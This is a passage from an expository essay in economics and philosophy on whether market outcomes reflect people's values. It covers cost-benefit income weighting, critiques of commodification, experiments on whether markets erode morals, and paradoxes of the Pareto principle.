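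- If the town switches back, Maria gains an apple and Tom loses a loaf. Maria could give him her extra apple. He would then have an apple and a loaf, which he prefers to two loaves, and she would have one apple, as before. This switch passes too.

Under the test, the town should therefore switch to whichever option it doesn't have. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails, but neither switch meets that condition, so the town still has no answer. The test's result depends on the starting point because what Maria and Tom would pay or accept depends on what they already have.

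### Leaving fairness to taxes

Many economists would accept all of this but still leave markets alone and redistribute through taxes and benefits, as the second welfare theorem suggests. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defended this view on more practical grounds in 1994.

They were answering people who accept that income taxes discourage work and conclude that other rules should do some of the redistribution. Suppose the income tax takes 30 per cent of each extra pound a rich person earns, and a regulation designed to help the poor costs that person another 2 per cent. The person then loses 32 per cent of any extra earnings. If the government scraps the regulation and raises the tax to 32 per cent, the rich have the same incentive to work and give up the same amount, but the regulation no longer distorts the activity it covered.

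If the government left the bicycle market alone and instead took £350 from the buyers and gave it to the owners, each group would be £25 better off than under the bicycle tax.

This is a strong argument against using a market to redistribute when a tax could do the same. It doesn't defend the distribution that an untaxed market produces. It also works only if the government makes the transfer, because a tax reform that parliament never passes doesn't help a poor patient. Weitzman observed that economists can always describe payments that would make prices better for everyone than some other system, but that the compensation "is practically never paid".

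Redistribution across a whole economy meets many frictions, so policymakers also act in single markets, with measures such as rent control and housing subsidies, according to a summary of Dworczak and colleagues' research by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago. A city council that worries about tenants, for example, can't rewrite the national income tax.

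Income taxes also miss some differences in need. Two bicycle owners may have the same income, but one is supporting a sick parent and needs cash so urgently that she will accept almost any price. An income tax treats them alike, even though one could tell them apart by how they behave in the market. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is weakest in such cases because it assumes that income is a good enough guide to who needs help. Giving people cash also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the draughty houses to be warm, even if the occupants would rather spend the money on something else.

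### How governments weight gains and losses

Officials face the same choice when they add up the costs and benefits of a regulation. U.S. federal agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. The traditional method counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. If people's willingness to pay reflects their wealth, this method gives the rich more weight for the same reason a market does.

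The main exception is the risk of death. Richer people will generally pay more for safety, but agencies use one figure for everybody. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) puts this figure, which economists call the value of a statistical life, at about $10 million to $12 million in 2022. A rule that cuts the annual risk of death by one in a million for two million people saves two statistical lives, so it is worth $20 million to $24 million a year in a rich suburb or a poor one. Since reductions in the risk of death make up the largest share of the benefits of federal regulation, much of the accounting already treats people equally. (This doesn't always favour the poor. If they have to pay for the safety themselves, through higher prices or lower wages, they may get more of it than they would have chosen.)

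The 2023 revision also let agencies weight other gains and losses by income. It gave the formula

*w* = (*y*/*y*ₘ)^(−1.4)

where *y* is the typical income of the group affected and *y*ₘ is the national median. With a median of $75,000, a dollar counts as about $4.66 for a household on $25,000 and as 25 cents for one on $200,000. The aim, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains it, is to make each weighted dollar stand for the same amount of welfare regardless of the person's income.

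The result depends heavily on the exponent. For the two patients, the formula multiplies her $952 by 16.8 and his $1,980 by 0.67, which makes her claim on the appointment about 12 times as strong as his, although her benefit in the example was only five times as large. An exponent of 1 would give a ratio of 4.8, which is close because the example assumed logarithmic utility, but nobody knows the true ratio for real patients.

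The weights drew heavy criticism, including a letter from all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis. One objection repeats the argument for redistributing through taxes instead. The formula would justify spending up to $116,000 of median-income households' money to protect a $25,000 house from flooding if its owners have an income of $25,000. The owners would surely rather have $50,000 in cash, which would cost everyone else less than half as much.

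Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the draft for OMB, gives other reasons for caution in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Cordes argues that the idea that an extra dollar is worth less to the rich rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, especially in comparisons between different people. It is also hard to know who bears a cost, since a manufacturer that has to cut its carbon emissions may pass the expense on to its workers or customers. And a single weighted total doesn't show whether a rule is efficient, unfair or both. Cordes would report the unweighted total, show separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians.

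Showing the figures separately is sensible, and the final version of the 2023 guidance went some way towards it by telling agencies to present unweighted results as their primary estimates. But an unweighted total is no more neutral than a weighted one, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1. That measures welfare correctly only if another dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner. The evidence for an exponent of exactly 1.4 is thin, but it is stronger than the evidence for an exponent of 0, which is what equal weighting assumes.

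In an executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) that February, President Trump told OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. The 2003 version was still in force a year later, according to Cordes.

Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center have since argued that the required analysis is of little help in deciding tax and benefit rules, because it leaves out the goals behind them. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026), published in November, contains extracts from their article. Suppose a rule moves $100 million from households on the median income to households on $25,000 and costs $5 million to run. In an unweighted analysis, the transfer cancels out and the rule shows a loss of $5 million. With the 2023 weights, it would show a gain of about $360 million. Leiserson and Bryant want the White House to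 exempt such rules from its requirement, though they still think economic analysis is useful for judging whether a transfer is worth the cost of carrying it out.

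## The case that some values cannot be expressed by buying and selling

Income weights would stop a rich patient from outbidding a poor one just because he is rich, but they would still measure how much people care about something by what they would pay for it. Some philosophers think this is the wrong measure for certain goods, even when the bidders are equally rich. Elizabeth Anderson, Mark Sagoff, Debra Satz and Michael Sandel each give a different reason, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

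### Different ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. Someone may love a child, respect a colleague, admire a painting and use a screwdriver. To use something, in her sense, is to treat it purely as a means to one's own ends. A man who only used his colleague would be valuing her in the wrong way, however useful he found her.

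Anderson thought market norms suit things that people properly use. Under these norms, buyers and sellers need not know each other, each may look after their own interests, and a dissatisfied customer leaves instead of arguing. One of her main examples of a good they do not suit is paid surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else for a fee. She objected that the contract requires the woman to suppress any love she comes to feel for the child.

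Markets do have one advantage when people value things differently. Satz (2010) points out in the first chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* that the buyer and seller of a Bible may disagree completely about its importance and still agree on its price.

Selling works best when the seller does not mind what happens to the thing sold. Suppose Maria has to sell an old horse, and a riding school offers £800 while a slaughterhouse offers £1,000. She can act on her affection for the horse by taking the lower offer. An economist would record that she prefers the riding school by at least £200, which is accurate but leaves out her reason. If the riding school resells the horse to the slaughterhouse a week later, it breaks no market norm, but it defeats the purpose of her choice.

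Anderson's view also changes what counts as a remedy. Satz (2019) reports in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?* that Anderson observed that the theory of market failure explains what goes wrong when markets are unavailable, not what is wrong with markets. An economist who blames pollution on a missing market will want to create one. But if a good should not be a commodity at all, creating a market in it makes things worse.

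### Citizens and consumers

Sagoff, a philosopher who writes about environmental policy, argued that people act both as consumers, pursuing what they want for themselves, and as citizens, judging what their community ought to do. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Mineral King, a California valley where Disney had planned a ski resort. Many said they would visit the resort and few wanted to hike in the wilderness, but the students overwhelmingly opposed building the resort.

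An economist might treat their opposition as one more preference and ask how much each student would pay to keep the valley wild. Sagoff called this a category mistake. In his view the students were making a claim about what was right, which other people could support or rebut with reasons. A juror who thinks a defendant is innocent is no more likely to be correct if she would pay a lot for an acquittal. (How often people's votes really depart from their purchases is a separate question.)

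This is a good reason not to treat a moral judgement as a bid, but it does little to help decide what to do. Citizens disagree about valleys too, and their votes can cycle, as they did over the town's empty plot. No government can protect every valley, so officials have to ask what protecting each one would cost. Market prices for land and labour help answer that, even for people who refuse to put a price on the valley itself.

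### Harm and equal standing

Satz is concerned more with what particular markets do to people than with what a sale means. She sees much to admire in markets. Under feudalism, servants and peasants depended on a wealthy landlord for their living, and Adam Smith thought the most important effect of commerce was to free them from this. But a market relies on the state to define property and enforce contracts, so Satz considers its transactions the concern of all citizens, including those who take no part in them.

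Debra Satz calls a market noxious if it does badly enough on any of four tests. People in the market may know too little about the deal, or have someone else deciding for them. They may be so desperate they would accept almost any terms. The trade may do extreme harm to individuals. It may also do extreme harm to society, by undermining the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals. Child labour can fail all four tests. A parent makes the decision, the family is often desperate, the work may injure the child, and a child who never goes to school may be unable to defend her rights as an adult.

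Satz describes parts of India where many poor people had sold a kidney and moneylenders came to regard kidneys as security for loans. A borrower who would never sell hers could then face worse terms than if kidney sales were impossible. This is a good answer to some defenders of markets, who argue that adding an option can never make anyone less free because people can always turn it down.

Satz's objection depends on facts about each market, so reform can sometimes answer it. A ban may not be the best reform. If banning child labour would push children into more dangerous illegal work, paying families to keep them in school may do more good.

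### Corruption

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Sandel separated two objections to selling things. One is that the sale is unfair because poverty forces people into it. The other is that selling some goods corrupts them. Only the second would still apply in an equal society. Sometimes the sale fails, as when someone tries to buy a friend. In other cases the buyer gets the good, but Sandel considers it a lesser version, such as a wedding toast that a best man buys from a website.

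Part of this argument is the psychological claim that paying people can drive out their other motives. Satz describes two well-known studies. In one, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness doubled. Parents kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine three months later. In the other, the economist Bruno Frey found that people became less willing to accept a nuclear waste facility in their neighbourhood when offered compensation.

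Plausibly, the parents had felt an obligation to the staff and now thought they were paying for a service. Or the parents may have learned from the fine how little would happen if they were late, and they would still have known this after it ended. Satz stresses that incentives do not always crowd out other motives. When they do, markets also work less well, because no employment contract can specify exactly how hard someone must work. An employer has to rely partly on workers' honesty or pay for costly supervision.

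Sandel's claim is harder to defend when buying and selling a good doesn't change anyone's motives. To show that a bought wedding toast is worth less than one the best man wrote, he needs a view of what toasts are for, and people disagree about that. He accepts this and wants citizens to argue openly about the meaning of goods. His argument moves the conflict from the market to politics without settling it.

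### Wanting only what one can get

Another problem is that people may adjust their wants to their circumstances. The title of the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and distinguished them from preferences that people change deliberately, as when someone trains herself to be content with less.

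Amartya Sen argued that the same thing happens to people who have been deprived for a long time. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were an especially deprived group, so they were probably not that much healthier.

A woman who has learned not to want medical care will not bid for it. A market that sells her none serves her well on the narrowest reading of "aligned". Weighting her bid to account for her income would not help her, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

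Votes and surveys have the same problem as markets, since they also depend on what people have learned to want. It is also hard to tell an adaptive preference from a sensible one. For example, a runner with bad knees who comes to love swimming has sensibly adjusted to what she can do. One partial test is to make the missing option available for a while and see whether people start to want it, but someone has to pay for that.

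### Whatever people may give away

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski answered many of these critics in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They argued that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. On their view, someone who may donate a kidney may also sell one. Selling child pornography is wrong, they held, but not because of the sale, since giving it away is wrong too.

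They argued, against Anderson and Sandel, that the meaning of money depends largely on convention. Cash might be an insulting anniversary present, but in many countries it is the normal wedding gift. If selling kidneys seems disrespectful but would save lives, they thought people should revise the convention instead of forbidding the sales. They answered objections like Satz's by distinguishing what people sell from how they sell it. A kidney market could have a minimum price, a waiting period, independent medical advice and a ban on using kidneys as collateral for loans.

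The principle that people may do for money whatever they may do for free survives some apparent counterexamples. One is that a judge may acquit a defendant for free but not for a fee. However, she may not acquit anyone as a favour either, because she must decide the case on the evidence.

Votes are a harder case. Tom is allowed to vote for a candidate because a friend asked him to. If he is therefore also allowed to sell his vote, a rich candidate can buy ten thousand votes from strangers, far more than anyone could get by asking friends. Each sale might be as harmless as the favour, but together they would destroy the political equality that Satz wants to protect. A defender of vote markets could cap the number of votes one person may buy, but that would be a limit on sales that was not needed for favours.

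Brennan and Jaworski's defence would also be in trouble if trading made people behave worse in general. Economists have tested this.

### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people in Bonn choose between receiving money and saving a laboratory mouse's life. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. The choice was real, because the mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved.

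Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, and 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they agreed. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 per cent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. When the researchers replaced the mice with coupons, people behaved much the same in a market as alone.

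Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Falk suggested that people in a market can excuse themselves by thinking, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will" (*Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release). Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that "erode" implies a lasting change in how people think or act, which their experiment could not show.

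Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, went further and argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. Shoppers rarely haggle. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and decides alone, like the participants who were offered €10. On this view, those participants were the ones in a typical market, and they behaved better than the people who bargained.

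They also compared how many mice died and found hardly any difference, with 45.9 per cent dying when people decided alone and 47.7 per cent in the pairs. Falk and Szech answered that a deal takes two people, and if each had a 45.9 per cent chance of accepting €10, both would accept only 21 per cent of the time. But as Breyer and Weimann replied, a person who would accept €4 can also make a deal with one who insists on €16. The right figure for comparison is therefore above 21 per cent and depends on the lowest price each person would accept.

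A simpler problem is that people who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained ten times. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round, so sellers had ten chances to give in. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants in Zurich could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many would accept 10 francs or less.

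| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one solo decision with ten rounds of bargaining reproduces Falk and Szech's gap almost exactly. When both settings have the same number of rounds, the differences are small enough to be chance. Using each person's middle price over the ten rounds, instead of the lowest, gives 57.1 per cent alone and 56.6 per cent in the market.

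About 60 per cent of the people who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. They claim only that neither experiment shows that markets erode morals, and do not rule out that markets sometimes do.

### "Someone else will"

Falk and Szech's second piece of evidence was that prices in their larger market fell over time, which they took as a sign of moral decay. But that market had two more sellers than buyers, and Sutter, Huber and colleagues showed in *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (2019) that this alone can push prices down. They had 640 students in Innsbruck trade in groups of ten. In half of the groups, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines, and in the other half it harmed nobody.

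Prices fell when there were six sellers and four buyers and rose when there were six buyers and four sellers, whether trading was harmless or cancelled a donation. Moral concern showed in the number of trades instead. Markets completed at least 97 per cent of possible trades when trading was harmless, but those with equal numbers of buyers and sellers completed only 67 per cent when it cancelled donations.

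People in the lopsided markets completed more of the harmful trades, up to 93 per cent with six buyers. This probably reflects how much one person's refusal could achieve. With five buyers and five sellers, anyone who refuses to trade prevents one of the five possible trades, but with six buyers and four sellers, a buyer who refuses prevents nothing because another buyer takes her place.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested what happens when any trader can be replaced by another. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for vaccines. Participants first said how much money they would need to cancel a donation, and the average was €1.42. Some then traded in markets where each person could trade only one unit, others in markets where each could trade three, and others in markets where any one trader could supply or buy every unit.

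Even the one-unit markets seemed to lower people's standards. Over four rounds, 89 per cent of traders in these markets cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once, compared with 59 per cent of people who decided alone four times. This conflicts with the Zurich result, although both studies matched the number of rounds. Some of the difference may be because the Zurich participants bargained in pairs, where either person could save the donation by refusing, while the Amsterdam groups had ten members.

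When anyone could serve the whole market, participants traded about as much as they would have if nobody had cared about the vaccines. The least profitable trades gained the buyer and seller only 20 cents between them, yet 83 per cent of people in these markets tried to make them, compared with 16 per cent in the one-unit markets and 32 per cent in the three-unit ones.

The excuse that someone else would trade anyway explains the result better than the possibility that a few callous traders did most of the business. People traded more when they thought others would replace them, and also when the researchers gave them information that made this seem likelier. The same result appeared when Ziegler and colleagues put people with similar, middling moral standards together and told them so.

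The participants' standards hardly changed. They rated the trades about equally inappropriate in all three kinds of market, and only slightly less so than when deciding alone. This supports the critics of markets better than the mouse experiment does, because people can keep their values and still take part in a market whose outcome doesn't reflect those values. Each trader may reason correctly that refusing would save no vaccines, but when everyone reasons this way, the children don't get the vaccines. As with the river that every resident would pay to clean, a rule that binds everyone could bring the outcome closer to what they value.

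Other experiments suggest that this is not the usual result when refusing to trade makes a difference. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found that responsible behaviour persisted when sellers faced more competition and buyers had less information, and was only slightly less common than in individual decisions. In a varied sample of Germans, Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) found that most people refused a trade that harmed others, though many first wanted to know what other people were doing.

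### Forty-five experiments on competition

These results differ partly because each team designed its own market and chose which harm to study. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much such design choices affect results. They invited researchers to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 delivered a working experiment. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, and within each design to a version with or without competition.

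The designs varied widely. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen and later decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, people won symbolic medals and then chose whether to raise or lower other people's payments.

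On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group without competition to about the 47th. When Huber and colleagues used each team's own planned analysis instead of a uniform one, the average effect was 0.085, but it fell just short of their strict threshold for statistical significance.

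The effect also depended heavily on the design. After allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Under the uniform analysis, seven of the 45 experiments found at least suggestive evidence of harm and two found at least suggestive evidence of benefit, so a team that ran only one experiment could have reported harm, benefit or no clear effect.

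It is not clear why the effect varied between designs. The type of moral behaviour, whether people competed for money, and whether bad behaviour helped them win explained only about 6 per cent of the variation. The effect also did not clearly depend on how highly other teams rated a design, although the better-rated half showed no clear harm when analysed separately. In four designs, people may have dropped out of the two versions at different rates, and excluding those designs reduces the average effect to 0.066.

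This study avoids the main weaknesses of the earlier ones, since no team could hide an unwelcome result and the organisers registered their analysis in advance. But competition is not the same as a market. People compete for medals without buying or selling anything, and two people can bargain over a used car without a rival. In 26 of the designs, the measured behaviour also affected who won. More cheating in those designs may show only that people had more to gain from it, as they might in a school exam. And a few minutes of online competition between strangers can't show what years of working in a market do to someone.

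### Markets outside the laboratory

Studies of longer exposure tend to find that people who trade more behave better towards strangers. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the traditional stories of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured the importance of markets in each society by counting how many of 30 concepts, such as trade, money and profit, appeared in its stories. He also counted concepts connected with helping others, trust, and emotions such as guilt and shame, and compared universal values, such as fairness and tolerance, with loyalties to family or homeland.

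Societies whose stories mentioned markets more scored higher on all four measures. A society that scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on helping others and 0.40 higher on universal values. The pattern held among neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. General modernisation doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because stories that mentioned education more emphasised universal values less.

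Trust might cause trade instead of the other way round, so Enke looked at differences in markets that come from geography. Societies had more reason to trade if they were near old trade routes or in areas with varied vegetation, where neighbours produced different goods. Markets still predicted morality when he used only these differences.

This method works only if geography affected morality solely through markets. Trade routes may not meet that condition, because merchants may have changed local morals by bringing a religion as well as goods. Enke measured the routes in the same way as an earlier study of how trade spread Islam, and he notes elsewhere that scholars credit moralising religions with making people more trusting and generous. The results were similar when he used vegetation alone, which partly eases this concern. Enke calls his causal evidence tentative, and also points out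 that counting words ignores their context. For example, a story about a merchant who betrays everyone's trust still mentions both trade and trust.

In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) gave 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages the chance to break rules for their own benefit. Some villagers were heavily involved in markets and others hardly at all, so the researchers could compare people who lived in the same place. Those who took part in markets behaved more morally towards anonymous people. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for childhood background, religion and other influences, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022). But the villagers were not randomly assigned to market work, and people who are comfortable with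 strangers may be more likely to choose it.

Random assignment would solve that problem. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) assigned workers in several countries to different pay schemes. In low-income countries, workers whose pay depended on outperforming others became more inclined to think some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, especially when the acts affected outsiders. The more productive workers gave more to charity and the less productive gave less. Like many of the 45 online experiments, this study tested competition for pay, which is only one part of a market.

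The field studies don't contradict the vaccine experiments, because they test different things. A trader may deal honestly with strangers and still sell a product that harms people she never meets, especially if a competitor would sell it anyway. In Greenland, the villagers outside the market also had a moral strength, since they treated people from their own village better than they treated strangers, while market participants treated both alike. Whether that makes the market participants more moral depends on whether people owe more to their neighbours than to everyone else, and people's values conflict on that too.

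## Whether a voluntary trade shows that the outcome is good

Two people rarely strike a deal unless both prefer it to no deal. Most defences of markets combine this with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. The trades that cancelled vaccine donations don't challenge the principle, because the children who would have received the vaccines had no say. Trades that affect only the people who agree to them are a harder test, and some of these also look doubtful. One person may want a deal because of what it does to the other's life, or the two may agree to it only because they disagree about what will happen.

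John Broome rejected the principle altogether, calling it "an ill-begotten hybrid" in a passage quoted on the web page *Pareto principle*. He thought that people's preferences could determine what a democracy should do, and that what is good for each person could determine what is good overall. But he thought it was a mistake to infer what is good from what people prefer, as the principle does.

### One book and two readers

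Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with choices that a liberal society leaves to the individual even when the neighbours feel strongly about them, such as the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

He then imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

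| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society has to rank the three outcomes.

1. Whether Prude reads a book is his own business. He would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads a book is his own business too. He would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
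3. Both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, it overrides either a personal right or a preference that both men share. Sen proved more generally that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, follow unanimous ones, and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. Unlike Arrow, he did not need to assume the independence condition or a complete social ranking, only a ranking without cycles.

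In a bookshop, Lewd and Prude can each exercise the right to choose for themselves. Lewd buys the book and Prude doesn't, but both would prefer that Prude bought it and Lewd didn't. The first welfare theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people care only about their own consumption.

### Could they sign a contract?

The obvious reply is that Prude and Lewd should make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Allan Gibbard built a version of this into the theory in 1974 by proposing that people can waive their rights, and will do so when insisting on them would backfire. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, the outcome Prude wants least. Prude therefore waives his right, the first step of the argument fails, and the cycle disappears.

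In a more appealing example from Gibbard, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who is willing. Edwin wants to stay single but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Edwin's ranking has the same form as Prude's, and Angelina's has the same form as Lewd's, yet few people would find it illiberal for Edwin and Angelina to marry.

Sen had two replies to the contract. First, preferring an outcome is different from choosing to bring it about. Lewd may relish the thought of Prude reading the book but still decide that whether Prude reads it is none of his business, and so never offer the deal. Second, the contract is hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude can get his first choice by leaving it in a drawer and saying he has read it. To prevent this, someone would have to watch him read, which would itself intrude on his liberty.

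The enforcement problem is real but limited, since anyone can check the colour of a house, and buyers in many American housing developments sign agreements about paint. Sen's first reply is a stronger objection. If Lewd declines on principle to offer the deal, the Pareto principle still implies that the result is worse than the one he declined to seek. So the contract answer supports people's freedom to make such deals, but it doesn't show that an outcome is good because everyone prefers it.

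Robert Nozick avoided the cycle differently, by denying that rights rank outcomes. On his view, people exercise their rights first, and society chooses only among the options that remain. This removes the contradiction, but Lewd still ends up with the book even though both men would prefer otherwise. Nozick could accept this because he defended markets regardless of their results.

### Leaving out preferences about other people

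The paradox arises only when people have preferences about each other's private choices, so another solution is to ignore those preferences. Without them, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so the bookshop gives both of them what they want.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, should not count because they undermine the promise to count everyone equally. Suppose a town can build a theatre, which 40 people would use, or a swimming pool, which 30 others would use. Another 20 would use neither but want the pool built because they admire athletes. If their preferences count, the pool wins by 50 to 40. The swimmers then get the pool because other people think well of them, which Dworkin regarded as a kind of double counting.

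John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only antisocial preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. He later excluded all external preferences, partly because a person with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more than a person with none. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended such filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued that people already do some of it themselves, since they tend not to voice their spiteful wishes in public debate and may be glad if nobody acts on them.

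But a filter this broad also removes sympathy and moral conviction. If a mother pays her adult son's rent, then under this filter she has lost money and gained nothing, although she may have spent it on what she cares about most. The filter also removes a vegetarian's concern for cattle, and no one else's preferences will replace that concern unless the rule counts the cattle directly.

Harsanyi's narrower filter would keep the mother's and the vegetarian's preferences, but someone has to decide which preferences are malicious. Prude might sincerely believe that the book would harm Lewd. Lewd would call that meddling, and their rankings don't show who is right.

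### A bet that both sides expect to win

People can also agree to a trade because they disagree about the facts. Suppose Maria and Tom have $200 each and bet $100 at even odds on whether the river will flood this winter. Maria is 90 per cent sure that it will, and Tom is 90 per cent sure that it won't. Each expects to gain

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80

They can't both be right, because the bet creates no money. It only moves $100 from one of them to the other.

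It also makes both of their futures riskier. If they have logarithmic utility, each thinks the bet is as good as a gift of about $69. But if the chance of a flood is really 50 per cent, the bet is as bad for each of them as losing about $27. Other probabilities don't rescue it. If Maria is right about the flood, for example, both would do better if Tom simply handed her $80, since each would have the same money on average and no risk. (Tom, of course, would never agree to that.)

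People can want the same thing for conflicting reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) calls this spurious unanimity. In its main example, a poor country with old traditions can have a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and ideas. The others treasure the old way of life and expect only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group is badly mistaken about what it will do.

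Mongin argued that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge. The observer has to look at the reasons behind the preference, and here those reasons conflict. The vote for the bridge therefore doesn't show that it is a good idea, though it may be one. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives war as another example. Two governments may both choose to fight because each is confident of winning.

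Mongin also showed that an observer can go wrong by trusting people who agree about the facts. Suppose an urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both then report that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and assumed the other drew a black one. An observer who hears both reports can work out that they drew two white balls, so the number is even. If the two heard each other's reports, they would realise this too.

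Maria could likewise reason that Tom's eagerness to bet suggests he knows something, or thinks he does. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs will not trade merely because they have since learned different things. So people who bet usually started with different beliefs, enjoy betting, or have made a mistake.

### Replacing the Pareto principle

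Banning every trade between people who disagree would go too far. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) shows why by comparing three trades.

- Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit.
- Ann thinks oil will probably cost more than $100 a barrel in a year and Bill thinks it probably won't, so they bet.
- Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance but can't face the risk. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, thinks the chance is only 30 per cent but puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit.

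The first two trades can be mathematically identical, with probabilities in one taking the place of tastes in the other, but tastes, unlike probabilities, can't be mistaken. Agnes and Barry also disagree about the facts, but their deal doesn't depend on that disagreement. Barry expects to gain as long as the chance of success is more than one in six, and Agnes gains from any chance at all.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore proposed that a trade counts as an improvement only if it passes two tests. Everyone involved must prefer it, and there must be some belief that, if they all shared it, would lead each of them to prefer it. The start-up passes both tests, but the oil bet fails the second because any probability that makes the bet attractive to Ann makes it unattractive to Bill. A regulator can apply the second test without knowing what anyone believes, provided it knows how much each party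 minds risk.

This test is more lenient than Mongin's argument. If the citizens who want change would also welcome a little extra convenience, then everyone would want the bridge under a shared belief that it would bring only convenience. The bridge would therefore pass the test, even though half the country wants it for a reason that horrifies the other half.

The test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose Abigail and Bart invest in a project that pays only Abigail in one situation, only Bart in another, and both of them well in a third. Each is certain that their own situation will arise, so both rule out the third. The project passes because they would both want it if they thought all three were equally likely. Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that people who disagree so sharply might both be wrong, but they admit that a pure bet could pass if a far-fetched possibility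 of bliss for everyone were added to it. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later raised the opposite worry, that the test may be too narrow for people who can't assign definite probabilities.

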